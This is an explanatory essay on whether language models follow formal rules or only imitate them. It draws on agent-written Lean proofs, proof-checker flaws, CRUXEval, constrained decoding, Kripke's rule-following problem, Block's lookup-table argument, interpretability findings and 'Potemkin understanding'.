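The number of tokens gives a rough idea of how good the agents' guesses were. The Fermat proof has about 10.5 million lines, excluding generated boilerplate, and the agents wrote about 570 tokens for each. At 20 tokens a line, that is nearly 30 tokens written for each one in the final proof. Because this includes planning, reviews and messages between agents, rejected drafts probably outnumbered accepted ones by no more than a few dozen to one. The compiler took 140 million tokens for 100,000 lines, or 1,400 a line, though many of those must have gone to debugging and rewriting code that already worked.

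Neither of Anthropic's accounts of the Fermat proof gives the share of attempts that succeeded the first time, but they do include a 7,300-line proof that the platform accepted on the first try. If each line had independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance of a proof that long having no errors would have been about 0.07%. However, the agents ran Lean on their files before submitting them, so the first submission wasn't necessarily the first draft.

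Better evidence comes from giving different models the same task. Carlini set every model in the Claude 4 series the same compiler project. The early ones could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that compiled Linux. Carlini probably improved his tools along the way, so the model may not explain the whole difference. But all these models had compilers and test suites to check their work, and if those checks were mainly responsible for the success, the weaker models should have got much further.

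A checker also can't propose what to prove. The Fermat agents had to choose thousands of intermediate statements that were true, provable and useful for the next step. When a statement is false, Lean only rejects each attempted proof, so an agent could waste days trying to prove it. Other agents therefore usually reviewed each statement before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones. On the last day, one false lemma passed its first review, but a second agent found a counterexample by working out a case that the first reviewer had only argued about. The agents reviewed statements by reasoning about their mathematical meaning, since Lean couldn't yet show whether they were true. They made mistakes, so individual reviews weren't reliable.

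### What a successful check leaves open

Proof checkers have bugs too. Lean has a shortcut that lets a proof rely on the output of a compiled program. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits found a string operation for which the compiled program disagreed with Lean's own definition. When the operation was used to extract one byte at an extremely distant position, the definition gave the empty string and the program gave the whole string. Together, these results proved that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted a short, fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

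The flaw was outside the kernel, the small core of Lean that checks each step. Lean can list the assumptions behind any proof, and its list for the fake proof included an extra assumption about the compiled program. Claude's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker also accepted it.

The more common problem is a correct proof of the wrong statement. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to translate into Lean the deliberately wrong step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is 9 times 3ˣ. The model wrote the step with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. The paper also cites a study of an agent that translated graduate-level mathematics. Lean accepted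 89.5% of its statements as well formed, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

The Fermat proof avoids this problem for its final statement, which is one line long and which a separate program confirmed matches Mathlib's. If an intermediate definition were odd, the final theorem would still stand. The software proofs are more exposed. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover programs that do one thing at a time on a simplified model of the processor and of Linux. They don't rule out other bugs in the same libraries. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a bug that a proof didn't rule out. Random inputs to a verified data-compression program revealed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on.

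### Predicting what a program will do

A model could conceivably write good code without being able to tell what the code does when it runs. CRUXEval, a benchmark that researchers at Meta and MIT released in January 2024, tests for this with 800 short Python functions. In one task, the model sees a function and an input and has to give the output. In the other, it sees the output and has to find an input that produces it. A question of the first kind might look like this:

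```python
def f(s):
    out = ""
    for c in s:
        if c not in out:
            out = c + out
    return out
```

Evaluating f("abca") requires state tracking, because a reader has to follow the string `out` as it changes from "a" to "ba" to "cba". The last letter is already in `out`, so the answer is "cba".

GPT-4 predicted about 69% of the outputs correctly when it answered directly and about 77% when it reasoned in writing first. In early 2024, many models that had improved a lot at writing code had improved much less at predicting outputs.

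In September 2025, Meta released Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model trained partly on execution traces. A trace records each line of a program as the Python interpreter reaches it, along with the values of the variables afterwards. For f("abca"), the trace would include each value of `out` in turn. The model predicted about 94% of CRUXEval's outputs correctly. It is also a reasoning model with a lot of other training, so the comparison with GPT-4 doesn't show how much the traces contributed. CRUXEval's functions are only 3 to 13 lines long, so success on them is weak evidence of success on programs that run for thousands of steps, where small error rates add up.

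Training on traces is very different from the condition in Bender and Koller's Java thought experiment, because traces include the inputs and outputs that they withheld. Traces are still text, and the model still learns by predicting the next token, so "trained only on text" doesn't mean the same thing as "trained only on form". The distinction hardly matters for English, because text can't contain the objects that English words refer to. It matters for programs because a program's meaning lies in its inputs and outputs, and text can contain any number of those. Code World Model's success therefore doesn't refute Bender and Koller's argument.

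### Blocking illegal tokens

Some of the code and data that models produce is valid because other software enforces the grammar. In grammar-constrained decoding, a program tracks which tokens the grammar allows next and sets the probability of every other token to zero before the next token is sampled.

For the strings with an even number of b's, the program would run the two-state machine alongside the model. The model could write a or b in either state, but the program would block the token that ends the string while the machine is in the state "odd". A token can contain several symbols, such as "bb", so the program has to run the machine through all of them to update the state. For nested formats, such as the JSON that models use to pass data to other programs, it also needs a stack.

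With this program in place, even a model that picked letters at random would write only legal strings, so perfect syntax under constraint is no evidence that a model has learned the syntax. The use of a constraint doesn't show that the model hasn't learned it, either. If a model gives illegal tokens a total probability of only 0.1% at each step, about 39% of its 500-token outputs would still contain an error without the constraint, which gives a developer good reason to block those tokens. Researchers can test what the model has learned by adding up the probability it gives to illegal tokens before the program removes them.

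These constraints also don't make an answer right. If a format requires a number, a model that would otherwise write "unknown" has to write a number. A context-free grammar can ensure that brackets match but can't generally ensure that a program declares each variable before using it, let alone that the program computes the right result.

### Is writing a parser better evidence than parsing by hand?

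The models Petty and colleagues tested were bad at parsing long strings themselves, but a program that does the parsing can be short. If a model can write that program but can't parse long strings itself, one might reasonably say that it understands parsing and is just bad at long calculations.

There is a good case that writing a working program shows understanding. A parser has a fixed length but must handle strings of any length, so its author can't just list familiar strings. The computer also does the bookkeeping, which avoids the slips that occur in work by hand. OpenNET reports that, in the same project as the software proofs, Claude wrote an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, for a subset of Python. On more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs, it gave the same result as the standard interpreter 99.95% of the time, and the exceptions were known edge cases. Someone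 who wrote that interpreter and then made a mistake tracing a Python program by hand would still know Python.

But textbooks and public code are full of parsers. Willison quotes a review of Claude's C compiler by Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler Clang, calling it "a competent textbook implementation". That is impressive, but recall could explain it as well as understanding could. Tolmach and Klaus describe a case where recall clearly gave the wrong answer. Researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how Etcd, a database, implements Raft, a method for keeping copies of data consistent. Claude returned essentially the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading models, descriptions of this kind scored near 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the real code.

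Writing a parser is better evidence than parsing by hand only when the language is new. Shelat and colleagues came close to testing this by asking models to write DFAs, which are small programs, for new languages, but the models had almost no room to work out their answers. In a better test, researchers would give a model an invented grammar and ask it to write a recogniser without running any code. They would then try the recogniser on legal strings and on strings one edit away from legal, and ask the model to judge the same strings by hand. If the program was correct but the answers by hand were wrong, that would mean the model had the rule but made mistakes applying it. If the program and the model went wrong on the same strings, the model had probably misread the grammar.

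## What would count as following a rule rather than imitating it?

A model might write a correct parser for a new grammar and still misjudge long strings when it judges them without running the parser. Whether it follows the grammar depends on what following a rule requires, which researchers seldom spell out. Some judge a system by its answers, and others by how it computes them. A third group excuses failures caused by limits such as memory, as linguists do for people, and a fourth checks whether a system acts on what it can explain. The language of strings with an even number of b's is a good test of each approach because its rule is undisputed.

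### Right answers on every new string

The simplest criterion is that a system follows the rule if it accepts every string with an even number of b's and rejects every other string. Experimenters can check only finitely many strings, so they assume the rest would go the same way. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke set out an argument against this kind of inference.

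Suppose a woman who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic replies that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which equals the sum when both numbers are below 57 and equals 5 otherwise. Every sum she has done fits both meanings, so nothing in her past justifies 125 over 5. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the sceptic concludes that no fact about a speaker's behaviour, mind or social life determines what she means.

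A machine meant to accept strings with an even number of b's could go wrong in the same way. It could be correct up to 56 b's and accept everything after that, so the shortest string it got wrong would be 57 b's. Liu and colleagues' transformers, which seem to count and then look up the total, failed in a similar way when the total had been rare in training. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, conclude that success on any finite set of new cases can't by itself show that a model has acquired a rule.

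One reply is that the woman means plus because she is disposed to answer 125, even if no one ever asks her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, this is one of the two most widely discussed direct answers to Kripke. It is easy to apply to language models, because researchers can run the same frozen model on many strings. But people are also disposed to make mistakes. If the rule is whatever a system is disposed to do, someone who regularly forgets to carry is following a different rule perfectly. *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2012) extends this argument to computers. A worn-out circuit that accepts bbb is faulty only relative to what its designer wanted.

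The other widely discussed answer is that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic fact about a person, one that can't be broken down into simpler facts. That may be true, but it gives an experimenter nothing to look for.

In Kripke's own solution, an answer counts as correct because it survives a community's practice of checking and correcting. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) uses this to argue that a machine can match the patterns of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, since nobody holds it to a standard. That argument seems hasty, because trainers reward and penalise a model's answers, users complain about them, and a proof checker rejects an agent's faulty steps as it works. Barman and colleagues argue more convincingly that a community's practice determines which answers are correct but does not reveal what ability produced them.

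Kripke's problem is also less serious for formal languages than for English. Researchers have already defined the target, so they don't have to work out what "even" means, only how the model will answer on untried strings. Finite tests can settle that if something limits which procedures the model could be running. If researchers knew that a system was a DFA with at most two states, its answers on seven strings (the empty string, a, b, aa, ab, ba and bb) would determine its answers on all the others. That limit would rule out the machine that goes wrong at 57 b's, which needs 57 states. Answers alone can't establish such a limit, though, and a transformer with millions of parameters could be running any of a huge number of procedures.

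### Right answers from the right kind of process

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued that even perfect answers wouldn't be enough to show intelligence. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. Their machine finds the stored conversations that begin like the current one, picks one at random and types its next line. Block says this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would converse as sensibly as a person for the whole hour.

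One objection is that the machine would have to store more conversations than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. He also describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly without knowing anything about chess.

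A table that listed the right answer under the even-b's rule for every string of up to 40 symbols would have about 2.2 trillion entries. It would pass any test on strings of those lengths, but few people would say that it follows the rule.

Block imagines Martians whose minds work very differently from ours and says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent, so he has no reason to object to the parallel method of combining neighbouring blocks. For the even-b's rule, that method needs only four facts, such as "odd and odd make even", and reuses them on strings of any length. The two-state machine also has four transitions. Liu and colleagues' models fall between following the rule and imitating it. Their counting works for any string, but they need a separate entry for each total to remember whether it is even.

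A heuristic fails instead because it tracks the wrong property. "Accept strings of even length" is as compact as the real rule and applies to strings of any length, but it is right only about half the time on random strings. Well-chosen strings quickly reveal the error, so ordinary testing detects heuristics much better than it detects tables.

Block couldn't say exactly what his machine lacks, but he called it a kind of "richness" in processing and suggested that it might involve applying abstract principles.

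### Signs of a principle inside a model

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, offer a more definite answer. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and distinguish three forms that researchers can look for inside a model:

- In conceptual understanding, one internal pattern stands for something however a text describes it. Researchers at Anthropic found such a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they turned it up to ten times its maximum, the model said that it was the bridge.
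- In understanding of the state of the world, a model connects these patterns into facts and updates them, as transformers trained on Othello do with the board.
- In principled understanding, a model stops relying on memorised cases and finds a compact procedure that covers them all.

Their main example of a principle comes from a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113, which means dividing the sum by 113 and keeping the remainder, so 55 + 71 gives 13. There are only 12,769 sums. The model first memorised the sums in its training set and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on unseen sums jumped to nearly 100%.

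The model had learned to treat addition as rotation. It turned each number into an angle, with 113 making a full circle, and combined the two angles with standard trigonometric formulas. It then scored each possible answer by turning back by that amount and taking the cosine of the remaining angle. The right answer, 13, scores 1, while its neighbours, 12 and 14, score about 0.998. Because these scores are too close to separate reliably, the model repeated the calculation at five different speeds of rotation and added the results. By disabling parts of the network at different points in training, the researchers found that this procedure had formed before accuracy jumped, which happened as the model gradually lost the sums it had memorised.

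The even-b's rule is addition modulo 2, so a model could follow it in the same way, with a half turn for each b and no turn for each a. After abba it would be back where it started, which means "even".

Beckmann and Queloz also describe a way to separate tables from procedures in large models. Merullo and colleagues measured how much small changes to a model's weights increased its average error across many inputs. Changing weights that matter for many inputs raises this error noticeably, while changing those that store a single fact barely affects it. Removing the weights that had little effect on average error mostly destroyed the model's ability to recite text but largely preserved its logical reasoning.

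An expert can find jet streams in the numbers of a climate model, but nobody thinks the model understands them. A reviewer suggested to Beckmann and Queloz that the Othello board might be in the transformer only in that sense. They answer that a linear probe can read the board and, more convincingly, that editing it changes which moves the model makes. They also found that the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, but they admit they didn't check whether the model uses this layout.

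A more damaging problem is that large models run many mechanisms at once. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combined an estimate of about 92, a calculation that the answer ends in 5, and another that it ends in 95. In a study of syllogisms, which are simple logical arguments, one mechanism handled the logic correctly, but others that judged whether the content was plausible sometimes overrode it. So finding a correct procedure in a model doesn't show that the procedure produced any particular answer.

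A compact procedure may also not be enough, since a two-state electronic circuit has one too. Beckmann and Queloz speak of a model *discovering* a principle, and requiring discovery would exclude the circuit. But it would also mean that the transformer whose weights Chiang and Cholak set by hand doesn't understand the even-b's rule, while one with identical weights found by training does. Block would resist this, since he thinks engineers could build a machine whose intelligence is its own.

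### Knowing a rule and performing with it

Nested sentences illustrate Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. English speakers easily follow "the rat the cat chased died", but most stumble over "the rat the cat the dog bit chased died". In both, the verbs pair up with the nouns from the inside out, like nested brackets. Linguists conclude that speakers know the rule for nesting clauses (competence) but run out of working memory when they apply it (performance).

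Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) applies this distinction to machines. He points out that some failures do reflect missing knowledge, as when an English speaker can't follow Mandarin. To tell whether a failure reflects missing knowledge or an obstacle to showing it, psychologists remove the obstacle. Babies drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at objects that float without support, so they probably expect things to fall. Researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language to get around its unsuitable vocal tract, but it still never learned the grammar.

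The same method works for language models. If removing a limit fixes a model's answers without teaching it anything, the model already had the competence. GPT-5.6 Sol did far better on Petri nets at higher effort, which adds no knowledge of them. But a longer input window wouldn't help a model that has never learned whether 80 is even.

Firestone has three suggestions for making comparisons fair, which he illustrates mostly with image recognition:

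- Researchers can put human limits on machines. Tiny changes to a picture can fool a machine while people notice nothing, but when researchers made a machine view pictures through a model of the retina, the changes needed to fool it also affected people.
- They can put a machine's limits on people. Some systems label meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" or "bagel". When people had to choose from similar labels, they tended to agree with the machine.
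- They can adapt the task to each side. People choose different parts of an image from machines when they have to recognise an object from a small patch, so each should get patches that suit it.

For a formal language, limiting people the way machines are limited would mean comparing a model that has to answer immediately with a person who sees the string briefly and has no paper. Adapting the task might mean putting spaces between the letters of bbbb, since a model may receive the string as a single token while a person sees four letters.

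Machines sometimes fail even with these precautions. Firestone describes nine image-recognition networks that performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. He couldn't trace the difference to any limit on the people or the networks, and concluded that it was deep.

On RELIC, models wrote less as strings got longer. Memory limits can't explain their failures if they had most of their token allowance left. But Block notes that linguists set aside boredom and distraction, as well as memory limits, when judging what a person knows. If a bored person still knows the grammar, a model that stops early might too, provided that it gets the answers right when made to do the work.

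We also need to test whether people follow the rule. In 2004, Tecumseh Fitch and Marc Hauser played people and monkeys sequences of syllables in the patterns ABAB and AABB. The people learned both patterns, but the monkeys learned only ABAB. With such short sequences, a listener could learn AABB by counting or by remembering a few patterns, so this is weak evidence that people apply the rule for aⁿbⁿ. A transformer trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of 500 has a much harder task. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against judging machines by an inflated idea of what people can do, a bias it calls "anthropofabulation". Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a person would need half an hour to check one of their strings, so few people would do well on these tests without paper.

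### Explaining a rule and then breaking it

Some models can state a rule but fail to apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) names this failure after the fake villages of Russian legend.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few predictable ways, so a teacher can infer understanding from a few correct answers. For example, a student who thinks a haiku has 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. The researchers call a set of questions a keystone if no person could answer all of them correctly while misunderstanding the concept. A system has Potemkin understanding if it gets a keystone right but misunderstands the concept anyway. Exams designed for people therefore don't work on models that can misunderstand in ways people don't.

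"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, taking a correct definition as the initial evidence of understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They were then asked to judge examples of each concept, write their own and edit existing ones. On concepts they had defined correctly, they got about 28% of the judging questions wrong and failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. The paper reports the judging failure rate as 0.55 because it uses a scale where 1 means guessing.

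In another test, a model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged its own work in a separate conversation. It disagreed with itself about 11% of the time. In a third test, models wrote and answered new questions on a topic and then graded answers to them, and about 31% of the grades were wrong. The researchers call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, since the test doesn't detect mistakes that the model itself misses.

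The last two tests don't seem to measure the same thing. In the table, 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as guessing.

| Model | Disagreeing with its own examples | Grading answers to its own questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.66 |

The least self-consistent models were among the better graders, so neither score reliably measures how coherent a model's concepts are.

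The argument also depends on the claim that any person who can define a concept can use it. Mancoridis and colleagues support this with examples of errors that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but many students can define a DFA and still build a wrong one. The researchers partly anticipate this objection with a stricter test. When they required a model to judge several examples correctly as well as define the concept, its later answers improved only modestly. All the models they tested are now old, and how often today's models would fail is an open question.

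A deeper problem is that the definition treats a system's understanding as a fixed list of verdicts, so one wrong verdict after a correct definition counts as misunderstanding. By that standard, someone who explains the even-b's rule perfectly and then miscounts the b's in a string of 1,000 symbols doesn't understand the rule. Barman and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had a similar gap between stating a rule and applying it. The model gave the correct formula for 191 of 214 school maths problems. When it then applied those formulas to a new set of quantities, it got 181 answers right, but only 90 when the quantities were much larger. The formulas hadn't changed, and a calculator might have fixed many of the errors without teaching the model anything about the problems.

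### Two experiments under four criteria

Barman and colleagues also gave models a rule for adding two numbers and asked them to write out every step. Each step adds the last digits and the carry, writes down one digit and passes on the remaining digits. For 47 + 85, the first step adds 7 and 5, writes 2 and carries 1. The second adds 4, 8 and 1, writes 3 and carries 1, and the answer is 132. On 100 pairs of five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 sums right but wrote out every step correctly for only 24 of them. On 35-digit numbers, it got 39 sums right.

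The table applies each criterion to this result and to the transformer that Liu and colleagues trained to track whether a string has an even number of 1s.

| Criterion | Liu and colleagues' transformer | Qwen3-32B adding |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | yes on strings like those in training, no on strings with unusual numbers of 1s | mostly yes at five digits, mostly no at 35 |
| Process | partly, since it seems to count correctly and then use an incomplete table | no for 66 of its 90 correct sums, if the rule is the one in the prompt |
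| Competence | no, because more memory wouldn't fill the gaps in the table | perhaps, because slips could explain most of the decline |
| Consistency | the criterion doesn't apply, as the model can't explain anything | no, because it had the rule and recorded different steps |

Whether Qwen3-32B counts as following a rule depends heavily on which rule it was supposed to follow. Some of the 66 sums may have come from another valid way of adding, in which case the model followed the rule of addition but not its instructions. In others, it may have used the instructed method but made a mistake in the record that didn't affect the sum.

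Barman and colleagues argue that a model with the rule should get worse gradually on longer numbers instead of collapsing. Their results allow a rough check. If the chance of a slip were the same at every digit, Qwen3-32B's accuracy would fall from 90% at five digits to 0.9⁷, or about 48%, at 35 digits. Its actual accuracy of 39% isn't far below that. Llama-3.1-70B would fall from 82% to about 25%, but it fell to 0%. So occasional slips can account for most of Qwen3-32B's decline but not for Llama's, even though both models were given the same rule.
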